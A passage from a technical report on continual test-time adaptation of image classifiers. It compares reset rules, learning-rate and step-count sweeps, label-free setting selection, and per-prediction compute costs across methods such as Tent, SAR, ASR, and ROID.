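A fixed schedule resets models whether or not they have collapsed, and a collapsed model keeps running until the next reset. SAR, a 2023 entropy method that skips unreliable inputs, instead keeps a moving average of the model's entropy and resets the model when the average falls below 0.2. A prediction of 0.95 for one class and 0.05 for another has an entropy of 0.2, so SAR resets the model only when it is nearly certain about almost every input, and the model can lose much of its accuracy before then.

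*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which SAR's reset rule never triggered a reset, even though accuracy on elastic distortion was only 13.9%. The experiment used a ResNet-50 with group normalization and started each corruption with a fresh source model. SAR received one ImageNet-C image at a time, with all images of a class in a row.

By contrast, when SAR ran through all 15 corruptions in sequence, the rule triggered about 9,000 resets per run, but average accuracy was still only 21.6%. Each reset restored a copy saved at the start of the current corruption, when the model had already deteriorated. For a reset to work, the copy must be saved before any adaptation.

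Hwang and colleagues then replaced only SAR's reset rule. Their detector stores one image for each predicted class, reclassifies the stored images from time to time, and resets the model if more than a quarter of them are assigned to one class. Since the memory is balanced, a long run of one class in the stream doesn't cause a false alarm. With this detector, SAR reset three times per run and reached 38.5%, compared with 35.9% when it was reset at every corruption, which suggests that updates from earlier corruptions were useful. EATA with a reset every 64,000 images reached 28.6%, but that comparison changes both the base method and the reset schedule.

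A detector can also monitor the data for changes. Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, pass every batch through a second, frozen copy of the source model and record the mean and variance of each channel in its last block. They compare these statistics with running averages using the KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. When the divergence jumps more than 15 standard deviations above its recent values, the program restores the source parameters before classifying the batch. Adaptation can't distort this signal because the second copy stays frozen.

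They applied the detector to Tent. The table shows error in per cent.

| Test stream | Tent, no resets | Reset at detected changes | Reset at the true changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.4 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 69.5 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Office-Home | 66.4 | 47.4 | 46.9 |

Resetting at detected changes worked almost as well as resetting at the true ones. Detection also worked on a CIFAR-100-C stream whose severity changed one level at a time, where Tent with detection had 26.8% error, compared with 28.1% for CoTTA and 34.9% for EATA. But resetting at every change can increase error. On impulse noise, the third kind of noise in a row on ImageNet-C, Tent had 69.7% error without resets and 73.8% with resets at the true changes. The detector also can't identify a model's collapse while the shift stays the same, and a change in the mix of classes could trigger it, because that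 also alters the channel statistics.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) replaces RDumb's fixed reset schedule with two detectors that use the model's predictions. One tracks the running mean and standard deviation of the entropy and triggers a reset when a new value is more than 2.5 standard deviations above or below the mean. The other does the same for the KL divergence between current predictions and a reference that represents earlier ones. On CCC-Medium, average accuracy was 41.6% for RDumb, 44.2% with the entropy detector and 43.8% with the KL detector.

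Most of the gain came when conditions changed fastest. The entropy detector raised accuracy from 37.4% to 43.1% at 1,000 images per step, but only from 44.7% to 45.2% at 5,000. The streams had one million images each, less than a seventh of the usual length. Mishra also chose the threshold on the same benchmark, but the two other thresholds he tried gave 43.5% and 42.8%, both above RDumb.

RDumb++ has a softer version that moves the parameters only part of the way back:

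θ ← λθ₀ + (1 − λ)θ

The evidence on soft resets is contradictory. In the main results, both detectors score 41.7% with soft resets, hardly better than RDumb, but the separate test of λ gives 44.3% for λ = 0.5.

### Choosing when and where to reset

Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), which Lim and colleagues published in March 2026, looks for predictions that crowd into a few classes. For each batch, it takes four steps:

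1. It averages the logits over the batch and turns the average into class probabilities p̂. The concentration is C = Σ p̂ log p̂, the negative of the entropy. With 1,000 classes it runs from −6.91, when p̂ is spread evenly, to 0, when one class has everything.
2. It compares C with a moving average C̄ of earlier values. If C is no higher, the average becomes μC̄ + (1 − μ)C and adaptation continues.
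3. If C is higher than C̄, it resets part of the network. The share of layers to reset, counted from the output, is r = 0.5 + 20(C − C̄), up to a maximum of 1.
4. After a reset, C̄ starts again at −log 500 = −6.21, high enough to delay the next reset.

For instance, if C̄ is −6.60 and the new batch has C = −6.59, r is 0.7 and the last 70% of the layers return to their source values. An excess of 0.025 or more resets every layer. These constants are for a ResNet-50. The weight μ ranges from 0.85 to 1 and increases with the share of the batch on which the adapted and source models disagree.

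Averaging logits gives confident predictions more influence than averaging probabilities does, which matters because confident errors drive the collapse. When Lim and colleagues averaged probabilities instead, accuracy on CCC-Hard was only 0.7%.

The trigger can fire even when the model is healthy. C̄ starts high and falls towards the usual level of C, so ordinary variation between batches will eventually push C above it. ASR's resets therefore depend partly on elapsed time. Lim and colleagues accept these false alarms. In a test on CIN-C, they found that a lower threshold caused more false alarms but improved accuracy. Their explanation is that a batch with lopsided predictions produces a harmful update even if the model is still sound.

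ASR resets the layers near the output because earlier work found that wrong labels damage those layers first. In a comparison on CCC, resetting the whole network gave an average accuracy of 35.4%, resetting the last half gave 37.9%, and resetting ASR's variable share gave 38.3%. Most of the gain comes from sparing the early layers, and varying the share adds only 0.4 points. Resetting only the last fifth gave 35.4%, the same as a full reset.

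ASR also has a penalty that pulls important parameters towards an average of their adapted values from before earlier resets, so that the model recovers some of what a reset erases. Without the penalty, accuracy on CCC fell by only 0.5 points.

Lim and colleagues added both kinds of reset to the same base methods, ETA and ROID. ROID is a 2024 method that mixes a little of the source model back into the adapted one at every step. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

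| Base method | Resets | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | None | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA | Every 1,000 batches | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA | ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | None | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID | Every 1,000 batches | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID | ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

ASR beats fixed resets by about 7 points on CCC-Hard and by 1.7 to 2.8 points on the other two. The researchers tuned ASR on 5% of one CCC-Hard run, which may inflate its result there, but they used the same settings everywhere.

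A further test, with one run per difficulty level, left out the parts of ASR unrelated to resets. With only ASR's resets, ROID reached 19.4% on CCC-Hard, compared with 14.1% with fixed resets and 11.8% with none. SAR's entropy rule lowered it to 5.3%, so badly timed resets can be worse than no resets.

CCC changes at regular intervals, which might favour resetting on a fixed schedule. Lim and colleagues therefore made a version in which each corruption lasts 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches, chosen at random.

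| Stream and base method | Timing | No resets | Every 1,000 batches | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC-Easy, ETA | Regular | 43.5 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| CCC-Easy, ETA | Irregular | 43.2 | 47.4 | 51.2 |
| CCC-Hard, ROID | Regular | 9.6 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| CCC-Hard, ROID | Irregular | 16.5 | 16.0 | 21.6 |

They emphasise the last two rows, where fixed resets went from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 0.5, and conclude that a fixed schedule can hinder adaptation when changes are hard to predict. But fixed resets did better on the irregular stream than on the regular one, and their advantage disappeared because ROID without resets improved even more. The first two rows are better evidence for the conclusion, since fixed resets did 2.1 points worse there with irregular timing, while the other two hardly changed. Each comparison uses a single order of corruptions.

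### Returning a little at every step

Several methods avoid abrupt resets by pulling the parameters back continuously. Let d be the difference between a parameter and its source value.

- CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights at every step. On average, this multiplies d by 0.999.
- ROID averages the adapted and source parameters, θ ← mθ + (1 − m)θ₀, which multiplies d by m.
- EATA adds a penalty λωd² to its loss, where ω measures how important the parameter is. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the penalty multiplies d by 1 − 2ηλω.

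All three shrink d by some factor q just below 1 at each step while new gradients enlarge it. If a gradient step moves the parameters by at most ηG, the distances form a geometric series, and with the same q for every parameter the total can't exceed

ηG / (1 − q)

For CoTTA, the bound applies only on average. For q = 0.999 the limit is 1,000ηG, about the same as for full resets every 1,000 steps. However, a full reset removes an error completely, while a gradual return leaves some of it to influence the next predictions. The limit also does not prevent collapse if collapsed parameters lie within it.

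CoTTA shows that this happens in practice, or at least that its restoration is too weak. In tests by Press and colleagues, its accuracy was 14.9%, 7.7% and 1.1% on the three versions of CCC, below the source model each time. EATA's penalty worked much better in those tests but failed on CCC-Hard in the rerun by Lim and colleagues, where adding fixed resets raised accuracy from 0.8% to 11.1%. On the other two versions, the resets added 0.4 and 0.7 points. ROID's averaging is the most reliable of the three on a ResNet-50, reaching 12.5% on CCC-Hard without resets.

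CoTTA's second safeguard, a teacher model, is weak on long streams. The adapting model (the student) learns from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. After n steps, the source model's share of that average is βⁿ. At the usual β = 0.999, this share is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000, so the teacher gradually absorbs the student's errors.

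In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) compared this teacher with one that never changes. They used only CoTTA's consistency loss, which trains the student to match the teacher's predictions, without random restoration or any other safeguard. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent.

| Teacher | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
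|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average of the student | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Frozen source model | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |

A student with a frozen teacher doesn't collapse, even though it is never reset during the stream. In a test of the full CoTTA method, a teacher updated with a slower moving average (β = 0.9999) beat the frozen teacher over 20 repetitions but fell well below it over 100, so slowing the average only postpones the decline. These models learn from a teacher instead of minimizing their own entropy, so the result may not apply to Tent, but it suggests that a fixed source of labels can partly replace resets.

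Returning to the source model may not help much if that model is almost useless, as it is on CCC-Hard. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes weakening the pull toward the source model when the source model's predictions have high entropy. Together with several other changes, this lowered the error of ROID with ASR on CCC-Hard from 84.6% to 83.8%. Without ASR, the modified method had 86.6% error, slightly more than plain ROID's 86.1%, so weakening the pull doesn't seem to help much by itself.

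A source model with poor accuracy can still be a good starting point for adaptation. BN-adapt keeps the source model's γ and β but is several times as accurate as that model on CCC-Hard. A few hundred steps of ETA starting from the same γ and β raise accuracy further.

### Stored parameters for recurring shifts

If the same conditions keep returning, a model could go back to parameters that suited them before. ReservoirTTA, which Vray, Tomar and colleagues proposed in 2025, stores several sets of adapted parameters so that it can do this. Lim and colleagues tested it as an addition to ROID. On the four recurring ImageNet-C corruptions, average accuracy was 38.0% for plain ROID, 36.8% with ReservoirTTA and 41.6% with ASR. Accuracy with ReservoirTTA rose from 31.5% to 37.1% over the 20 passes, but it started lower and never caught up.

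ReservoirTTA did better on CCC-Easy, where EATA with ReservoirTTA reached 51.5%, slightly more than any version of ASR. On CCC-Hard, it raised ETA only from 0.3% to 1.2%. Storing several sets of parameters doesn't help if all of them deteriorate. On CCC-Medium, ETA and EATA with ReservoirTTA have identical scores in all nine runs, which suggests a copying error, so those figures are best left aside. All these results come from a paper that proposes a competing method.

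### Why experiments disagree about the interval

Press and colleagues found the best interval near 1,000 batches, but 20,000 seems to work best in a test by Lim and colleagues, who replaced ASR's trigger with a fixed interval and kept most of its other parts. The table compares these variants with plain ROID and with ordinary fixed resets on the same runs.

| Variant of ROID | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
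|---|---|---|---|
| No resets | 49.7 | 40.2 | 11.8 |
| Full resets, T = 1,000 | 49.6 | 39.8 | 14.1 |
| Other ASR parts, T = 1,000 | 16.0 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| Other ASR parts, T = 10,000 | 49.9 | 39.7 | 15.8 |
| Other ASR parts, T = 20,000 | 49.8 | 40.6 | 17.2 |
| Other ASR parts, T = 50,000 | 49.9 | 40.2 | 14.3 |

At T = 1,000, the modified version performs far worse than the source model, but full resets at the same interval don't cause this failure. It must come from how frequent resets interact with the other parts of the modified version, perhaps the partial reset or the penalty. The test therefore doesn't show that 20,000 is a better interval for RDumb. Above 10,000, the choice of interval makes little difference except on CCC-Hard.

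ROID's best reset interval is still likely to be longer than ETA's, because ETA's errors accumulate freely between resets, while ROID removes part of its errors at every step and declines more slowly. Resets every 1,000 batches lowered ROID's accuracy by 0.2 points on CCC-Easy and 0.4 on CCC-Medium. These losses were small but appeared in all nine runs of both versions. On CCC-Hard, the same resets raised accuracy in all nine runs, by 2.9 points on average.

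The same reset interval, counted in images, can also allow very different numbers of updates. With one update per batch, 64,000 images produce 1,000 updates at a batch size of 64, but 64,000 updates when images arrive one at a time, as in the tests by Hwang and colleagues. A larger learning rate calls for a shorter interval because each update can move the parameters further. Neither of the two interval experiments used plain Tent, which lacks ETA's filter and may need more frequent resets.

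Stream length explains at least part of another disagreement. With ViT-B/16 on CCC-Hard, *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* reports 76.0% error for plain ROID, 76.5% with fixed resets and 84.0% with ASR. Lim and colleagues found the reverse order, with errors of 85.7%, 74.3% and 71.9% (converted from accuracy). They ran the full length of CCC, and the standard deviation of 8.2 points for plain ROID suggests that it collapsed in some runs.

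The other runs had only 50,000 images, or 782 batches of 64. A model that resets every 1,000 updates would never reset, so the half-point loss with fixed resets needs another explanation. ASR can reset much earlier, and its 8-point loss may come from resetting on a stream too short for ROID to collapse.

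## Sweeps of learning rate and number of steps

A reset interval limits how many updates can build up, while the learning rate and the number of steps per batch determine how much each batch changes the model. Settings that work well online can leave an episodic model almost unchanged, and settings strong enough for an episodic model can ruin an online one.

### The same rate under the two rules

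In the two-class model at γ = 4, an online model with a learning rate of 0.1 and one step per batch brings β halfway to its correct value after about 137 batches. An episodic model has to cover the same distance within one batch, so it needs either about 137 steps on that batch or a single step at a rate of about 10, which is 100 times as high.

Real networks have the same problem. If the gradient stays roughly constant, the distance from the source model is proportional to the learning rate times the number of updates since the last reset. The average online prediction on an ImageNet-C copy comes after about 390 updates. An episodic model that makes one update and then predicts with a second forward pass would need a learning rate about 390 times as high to move as far. Momentum can widen the gap up to tenfold, because it lengthens later steps by accumulating past gradients, and each reset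 clears that accumulation.

The two models would differ even if they moved the same distance. The online model's updates come from about 25,000 images, while the episodic model's single large step depends on 64, so that step follows the peculiarities of its images more closely. At a low learning rate, such peculiarities partly cancel out across batches, which is the main reason an online model can benefit from small steps.

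### Tent's default settings

By default, Tent takes one step per batch. Its learning rate is 0.00025 with batches of 64 on ImageNet, and 0.001 with batches of 128 on the other datasets. Wang and colleagues used smaller batches than in training to save memory, and lowered the learning rate by the same factor.

Lowering the rate compensates for the extra steps that smaller batches take on the same images. A batch of 256 gives one step along the average gradient, while four batches of 64 give four steps. If the parameters barely change between steps, four steps at a quarter of the rate add up to the single large step. At the original rate, they would move the model four times as far.

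This argument assumes that updates accumulate. An episodic model returns to its source parameters after each batch of 64, so it never takes the other three quarter-length steps, and the lower rate only makes the correction smaller. A small batch gives a noisier gradient, which is a separate reason for caution, but this doesn't imply that the rate should fall in proportion to the batch size.

Researchers don't apply the rule consistently even for online updating. *REALM* (2023), a paper on adapting to single images, divides Tent's ImageNet rate by 32 for a batch size of one, giving about 0.0000078, although strict proportion would require dividing by 64. For SAR on residual networks, it divides by only 16.

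### A grid of rates and steps

For TTAB, Zhao and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of steps together on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. The worst combination lowered online Tent's accuracy by 59.2 points. Tent's best average over all 15 corruptions was 78.3%, and Gaussian noise is usually harder than average, so the worst combination probably left accuracy below 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

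They found the same sensitivity on every corruption type. Keeping one step per batch and slightly varying the rate, as many papers do, didn't reliably improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

Zhao and colleagues examined the decline more closely with another method, SHOT. With one step per batch and a high learning rate, SHOT's accuracy fell as the stream went on. With a lower rate, taking several steps per batch raised accuracy from 69.2% to 70.9%, but taking even more reduced it to 68.4%. They call this over-adaptation to previous batches. We can't infer from these results how many steps Tent should take, because Tent changes far fewer parameters than SHOT.

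The benefit of extra updates also depends on the data. Wang and colleagues used offline Tent to adapt a house-number classifier to each of three test sets (MNIST, MNIST-M and USPS), for one epoch and for ten. On USPS, a set of handwritten digits, increasing the run from one epoch to ten reduced error from 16.3% to 14.4%. On MNIST-M, where the digits have coloured backgrounds, it reduced error only from 37.0% to 36.8%. USPS has only 2,007 test images, or 16 batches, so one epoch may have been too short there.

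### Why the best step for one batch can hurt the next

In TTAB, Zhao and colleagues found that even when they used true labels to choose the number of steps, starting each batch from the parameters that did best on the previous one soon lowered accuracy. This happened with SHOT at various learning rates, and also with Tent.

This happens because the oracle considers only the current batch. Suppose the model classifies 45 of 64 images correctly after 3 steps and 46 after 40. The oracle selects 40 steps to gain one image, and the next batch then starts from parameters that have moved much further to fit images that won't appear again.

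Write mₜ for the number of steps chosen on batch t and aₜ for the accuracy on that batch. Online, the total to maximize is

a₁(m₁) + a₂(m₁, m₂) + a₃(m₁, m₂, m₃) + …

Each choice affects every later term, so choosing the best m₁ for the first term can lower the rest. Zhao and colleagues call this batch dependency. Under episodic updating, the total is

a₁(m₁) + a₂(m₂) + a₃(m₃) + …

Episodic runs still need a good learning rate and number of steps, but the best choice for each batch also gives the best total, because a reset removes that choice's effect on later batches.

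Zhao and colleagues also tried to reduce batch dependency with EATA's penalty on drift and CoTTA's random restoration of source weights. Both helped somewhat, but results still varied widely across learning rates and step counts. Each also adds a strength setting to choose.

### Step counts when nothing carries over

In TTAB's episodic runs, the oracle beats BN-adapt by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10-C. Using a fixed number of steps, up to 50, can't do better on average at the same learning rate, because that number was always among the oracle's options. A different learning rate might still give a larger gain.

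Learning rate and number of steps interact similarly under other objectives. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) studies artificial agents that develop their own language for describing images. At test time, the sender improves its messages using a verifier, a model that stands in for the receiver. Lower learning rates generally needed more steps, and accuracy rose with the number of steps up to a point and then fell. The paper attributes the decline to the verifier being only an approximation of the receiver. Entropy is also an imperfect proxy for error, so the same explanation could apply to Tent.

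*Semantic Self-adaptation* (2022) trains a segmentation model on its own confident predictions for a single image. The model's accuracy fell only moderately as the learning rate and the confidence threshold moved away from their best values. This drop is much smaller than the collapse in TTAB's online sweep, but the task and loss also differ, so comparing the two results can't isolate the effect of resetting.

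### Batch size changes the number of updates

In the batch-size experiment of Guha Majumdar and Saha, online Tent averaged 83.82% accuracy with batches of 32, 85.06% with 128 and 84.77% with 512. BN-adapt improved with every increase in batch size in all 12 combinations of corruption and severity, but Tent did so in only five and peaked at 128 in the other seven. On images with severely reduced contrast, for example, Tent's accuracy rose from 88.30% to 88.38% and then fell to 87.79%.

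All the experiments use a learning rate of 0.001 for Adam. Adam's steps are usually no longer than about the learning rate, and larger batches mean fewer steps. Over one condition, the updates could therefore move a parameter by a total of roughly 0.31 with batches of 32, 0.08 with 128 and 0.02 with 512. Tent may have adapted too little at 512. Raising the rate to 0.004 at that size, in proportion to the increase in batch size from 128, would test this.

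Cygert and colleagues tested Tent on the 15 CIFAR-100-C corruptions in sequence, using the same grid of settings for each of four batch sizes. The learning rates ran from 0.0000156 to 0.001, each with and without momentum of 0.9. Momentum can lengthen steps tenfold, so the highest learning rate with momentum can move the model about 640 times as far per step as the lowest without it. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three ways of choosing a setting from the grid.

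| Batch size | Approximate updates | Oracle | Median setting | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15,000 | 60.16 | 54.46 | 5.32 |
| 32 | 4,700 | 65.62 | 64.21 | 25.94 |
| 64 | 2,350 | 66.91 | 65.39 | 57.94 |
| 128 | 1,180 | 67.59 | 65.81 | 66.10 |

Bad settings did less harm with larger batches, which give better normalization statistics and allow fewer updates. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Choosing the setting with the lowest entropy came within 1.5 points of the oracle at a batch size of 128, but selected a collapsed model at a batch size of 10.

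On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, paintings and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, the lowest-entropy setting matched the oracle's accuracy at 64 and 128. At 10 it gave 11.01%, far below the source model's 36.17%. The rule probably selects the settings that change the model most. This works when the stream is too short for those settings to cause collapse.

Hwang and colleagues ran Tent on ImageNet-C with a batch size of one, using a ResNet-50 with group normalization and starting from the source model for each corruption. Accuracy averaged 24.1%, with 69.8% on brightness changes but only 1.5% on fog. In TTAB, an unadapted network of the same type classified about 34% of foggy images correctly. Hwang and colleagues call their protocol "episodic" because it resets between corruptions, but it is online by this report's definition because parameters carry over from image to image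 within each corruption.

### Choosing settings without labels

A deployed system needs some way to choose settings without test labels. Cygert and colleagues compared several measures that could replace test accuracy:

- Source accuracy is the adapted model's accuracy on labelled images from the training distribution. It falls when the model forgets what it learned in training.
- Consistency measures whether the model gives similar predictions for an image and an altered copy of it, for example with different colours or added blur.
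- Soft neighbourhood density measures whether images with similar predictions lie close together in the model's feature space.
- Entropy measures the model's confidence, which Tent already optimizes.

The table shows Tent's percentage accuracy with batches of ten, on the original test streams and on streams that repeat the same data ten times.

| Rule for choosing the settings | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C, ten times | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R, ten times |
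|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.55 | 53.55 | 36.17 | 36.17 |
| Source accuracy | 59.93 | 60.36 | 37.43 | 37.92 |
| Consistency | 59.56 | 36.09 | 38.30 | 37.78 |
| Neighbourhood density | 40.78 | 1.91 | 36.51 | 37.92 |
| Lowest entropy | 5.32 | 1.90 | 11.01 | 1.84 |
| Median setting | 54.46 | 13.90 | 37.55 | 27.12 |
| Oracle | 60.16 | 60.36 | 38.92 | 38.94 |

Of the rules here that need no test labels, only source accuracy beat no adaptation in all four columns. But it needs labelled training data, which may not be available after deployment, and it tends to choose cautious settings. On ImageNet-C it gave Tent 27.98%, compared with the oracle's 31.37%.

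Consistency worked well on the short CIFAR-100-C stream but not on the long one. The standard deviation on the long stream was 24 points over three runs, so the selected model apparently worked in some runs and had collapsed in others. Neighbourhood density can also favour a collapsed model, because putting all images into one cluster makes the neighbourhoods dense.

The median setting lost about 40 points when the CIFAR-100-C stream became ten times as long, while the oracle lost nothing. A suitable setting therefore existed for the long stream, but a typical setting that was safe on the short stream was no longer safe. This fits the toy model, in which the limit on drift grows with both the learning rate and the number of updates.

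MEMO resets after every image. Its accuracy, averaged over five datasets, ranged only from 47.3% to 48.5% across the label-free rules and settings taken from another dataset, while Tent's ranged from 16.4% to 48.0%. Cygert and colleagues copied MEMO's short-stream results for the long streams, since an earlier image can't affect a later one. Resetting may not explain all of MEMO's stability, because MEMO also averages predictions over altered copies of each image, and some of the alterations resemble the benchmark's corruptions.

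These selection rules are also harder to use than they appear from the table. Cygert and colleagues ran every setting over the whole stream, then chose one by its accumulated score. A live system would have to run several models in parallel and switch between them, which multiplies the computation. Early scores can also be misleading. When they used consistency to choose settings for SAR on ImageNet-R, the run that looked best at first steadily lost accuracy, and the best run wasn't selected until about the 1,100th batch.

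*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports similar problems in medical image segmentation. Performance depended heavily on the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of layers updated. Entropy and consistency fluctuated too much under shifts and noise to give stable results across medical centres.

In *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation for Segmentation*, Janouskova, Shor and colleagues (2023) tuned the settings for models that restart from the source parameters on every image. They did this on labelled training images with artificial corruptions added, then tested on real shifts. This procedure suits episodic updating because the order and length of the future stream don't matter. The tuning images still have to resemble the real shift, and the best settings in the study varied with the kind of shift.

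### Learning rates that adjust themselves

An adaptive method can change the rate during the stream instead of fixing it in advance. Maharana, Zhang and Guo (2024), in *PALM*, give every parameter its own rate. For each batch, PALM first selects layers that seem to need adaptation. It measures how far the model's softened predictions are from giving all classes equal probability, computes the gradient of that distance, and freezes the layers where the gradient is large. For each parameter θ in the remaining layers, it then computes a sensitivity S and updates a moving average S̄:

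S = |θ · ∂L/∂θ|

S̄ ← αS + (1 − α)S̄

rate = κ · |S − S̄| / S̄

Here L is the distance from equal probabilities, α is the weight of the current batch, and κ is a fixed base rate. With α = 0.5 and an earlier average of 2, a new sensitivity of 2 gives a rate of zero. A new sensitivity of 4 raises the average to 3 and gives a rate of κ/3. The method therefore takes larger steps when the sensitivity changes and nearly stops when it is steady.

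Maharana and colleagues set α to 0.5 or higher, and at those values the base rate κ is also the maximum rate. If S is below S̄, their difference can't exceed S̄. If S is above S̄, the same limit holds because S̄ is at least half of S. PALM can lower a parameter's learning rate, but someone still has to choose κ. Maharana and colleagues used 0.0005 on the CIFAR sets and 0.00005 on ImageNet-C.

They tested PALM on the 15 level-5 corruptions in sequence, without resets. The table gives mean error as a percentage. LAW is an earlier method that adjusts learning rates layer by layer, and the last three rows use general-purpose optimizers with adaptive rates.

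| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN-adapt | 20.4 | 35.4 | 68.6 |
| Online Tent | 20.7 | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| LAW | 17.2 | 31.7 | 61.0 |
| PALM | 15.5 | 30.1 | 60.1 |
| PALM without consistency loss | 16.8 | 30.4 | 63.9 |
| LARS | 18.9 | 34.1 | 62.0 |
| Prodigy | 20.4 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Adafactor | 73.8 | 97.7 | 99.2 |

PALM had the lowest error on all three sets, but its adaptive rates don't account for the whole improvement. It also skips high-entropy predictions, updates layers that Tent doesn't, and trains the model to give consistent predictions for altered images. Without that consistency loss, PALM did worse than Tent on ImageNet-C.

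Both general-purpose optimizers, Prodigy and Adafactor, failed. Prodigy's errors are almost identical to BN-adapt's, which suggests that its learning rates were so small that the parameters barely moved. Adafactor's error is close to that of random guessing on the two larger sets, so its steps were probably far too large. An optimizer designed for training with labels can't be relied on to find a safe learning rate for entropy minimization.

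PALM replaces one sensitive setting with several others, including the softening of the predictions and the threshold for freezing layers. Maharana and colleagues used different values for each dataset. They also tested only one pass through the corruptions, so the results don't show whether the method would keep working on a stream as long as CCC. PALM limits the learning rates but doesn't require a minimum number of quiet batches between large steps, so the possible drift still grows with the length of the stream.

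Hwang and colleagues reduced the need for tuning by changing the objective instead of the learning rate. Their method, OriTTA, moves image features towards target points computed from the source model before the stream begins. It also sets its main distance scales from that model. At a batch size of one, it had the highest mean accuracy in all sixteen combinations of network, reset protocol and class order, without separate tuning for each. It reached 49.6% in the ImageNet-C test where Tent averaged 24.1%.

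## Measurements of computing cost per prediction

An episodic model often needs extra steps, which take computing time. Counting passes through the network gives a rough measure of this time. Let a forward pass take 1 unit of time and a backward pass, which computes the gradients, take b units.

### Counting passes

Measured in forward passes, BN-adapt uses 1 unit of compute per input because it only runs forward. Online Tent uses 1 + b, where b is the compute for a backward pass, because the forward pass that gives the prediction also gives the entropy for the update. Episodic updating with K steps and a fresh prediction afterwards uses K(1 + b) + 1. Some methods also make A altered copies of each input and run every step on all of them, which uses about KA(1 + b) + 1.

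The value of b depends on which parameters change. Take a layer that multiplies its input x by weights W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The backward pass can involve two products:

Wᵀg and gxᵀ

The backward pass through a layer with weights W computes two products. The first carries the gradient back to the previous layer, and the second is the gradient for W. Each takes about as many multiplications as the forward pass, so b, the ratio of backward to forward computation, is near 2 when all weights change. Tent freezes W and skips the second product, which brings b close to 1. The gradients for γ and β, the scale and shift in the normalization layers, add only a few operations per value, while a 3-by-3 convolution over 256 channels needs 2,304 multiplications per output value.

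Tent updates less than 1% of the network's parameters, but b can't fall much below 1. The first normalization layer is close to the input, so backpropagation has to run through almost every layer to reach it.

| Procedure | Cost if b = 1 | Cost if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BN-adapt | 1 | 1 |
| Online, one step | 2 | 3 |
| Episodic, K = 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Episodic, K = 10 | 21 | 31 |
| Episodic, K = 1, A = 32 | 65 | 97 |
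| Episodic, K = 10, A = 32 | 641 | 961 |

One-step episodic Tent in its default order costs 1 + b for predictions that BN-adapt makes for 1.

### Time on a graphics card

*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) timed several methods on an Nvidia RTX 4080, using a ResNet-50 and batches of 64 images. The last three rows of the table are estimates from Tent's measured times, assuming every step takes equally long.

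| Procedure | Milliseconds per batch | Relative to source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 38.7 | 1.0 | measured |
| BN-adapt | 41.1 | 1.1 | measured |
| Online Tent | 97.1 | 2.5 | measured |
| ETA | 97.7 | 2.5 | measured |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 | 3.1 | measured |
| SAR | 195.2 | 5.0 | measured |
| Episodic Tent, K = 1 | 138 | 3.6 | calculated |
| Episodic Tent, K = 10 | 1,012 | 26 | calculated |
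| Episodic, K = 1, A = 32 | 3,148 | 81 | calculated |

Tent's forward pass takes 41.1 ms and everything after it takes 56.1 ms, so b is about 1.4 in practice. SHOT-IM, a variant of SHOT that updates the whole feature extractor, takes 79.8 ms after the forward pass, which gives a b of 1.9. SAR computes two gradients per update, and its time is almost exactly twice Tent's. This supports the assumption behind the calculated rows.

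If each camera sends 30 images per second, one such card could serve about 22 cameras with online Tent, 15 with one-step episodic Tent, or two with ten-step episodic Tent.

Online and episodic updating also differ in how long each prediction takes. Online Tent gives its prediction after 41 ms and can update while it waits for the next batch. An episodic model that uses its own update has to compute the gradient on the current batch before it predicts, so its prediction would take about 138 ms even with one step.

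*Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) reports that MEMO, a widely used episodic method, took 54 times as long as the unadapted model. The formula gives a ratio of at least 129 for 64 copies per image, the usual number for MEMO. The measured ratio is probably lower because a graphics card processes many copies in parallel, while a single image leaves much of it idle.

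### Why skipped inputs may save no time

EATA's filter can save backward passes because the inputs it rejects don't contribute to the update. According to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), ETA needed 31,741 backward passes for 50,000 ImageNet-C images at severity level 3, averaged over the 15 corruptions. Tent needs 50,000, and MEMO needs 3.2 million. If b = 1, ETA's average compute per prediction would fall from 2 to 1.63. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) reports that EATA's penalty on drift requires 2,000 extra forward and backward passes, which are run only once.

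Despite these savings, ETA was no faster than Tent when timed. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to PyTorch, the software library they used, which computes gradients for every image in the batch even if the loss includes only some of them.

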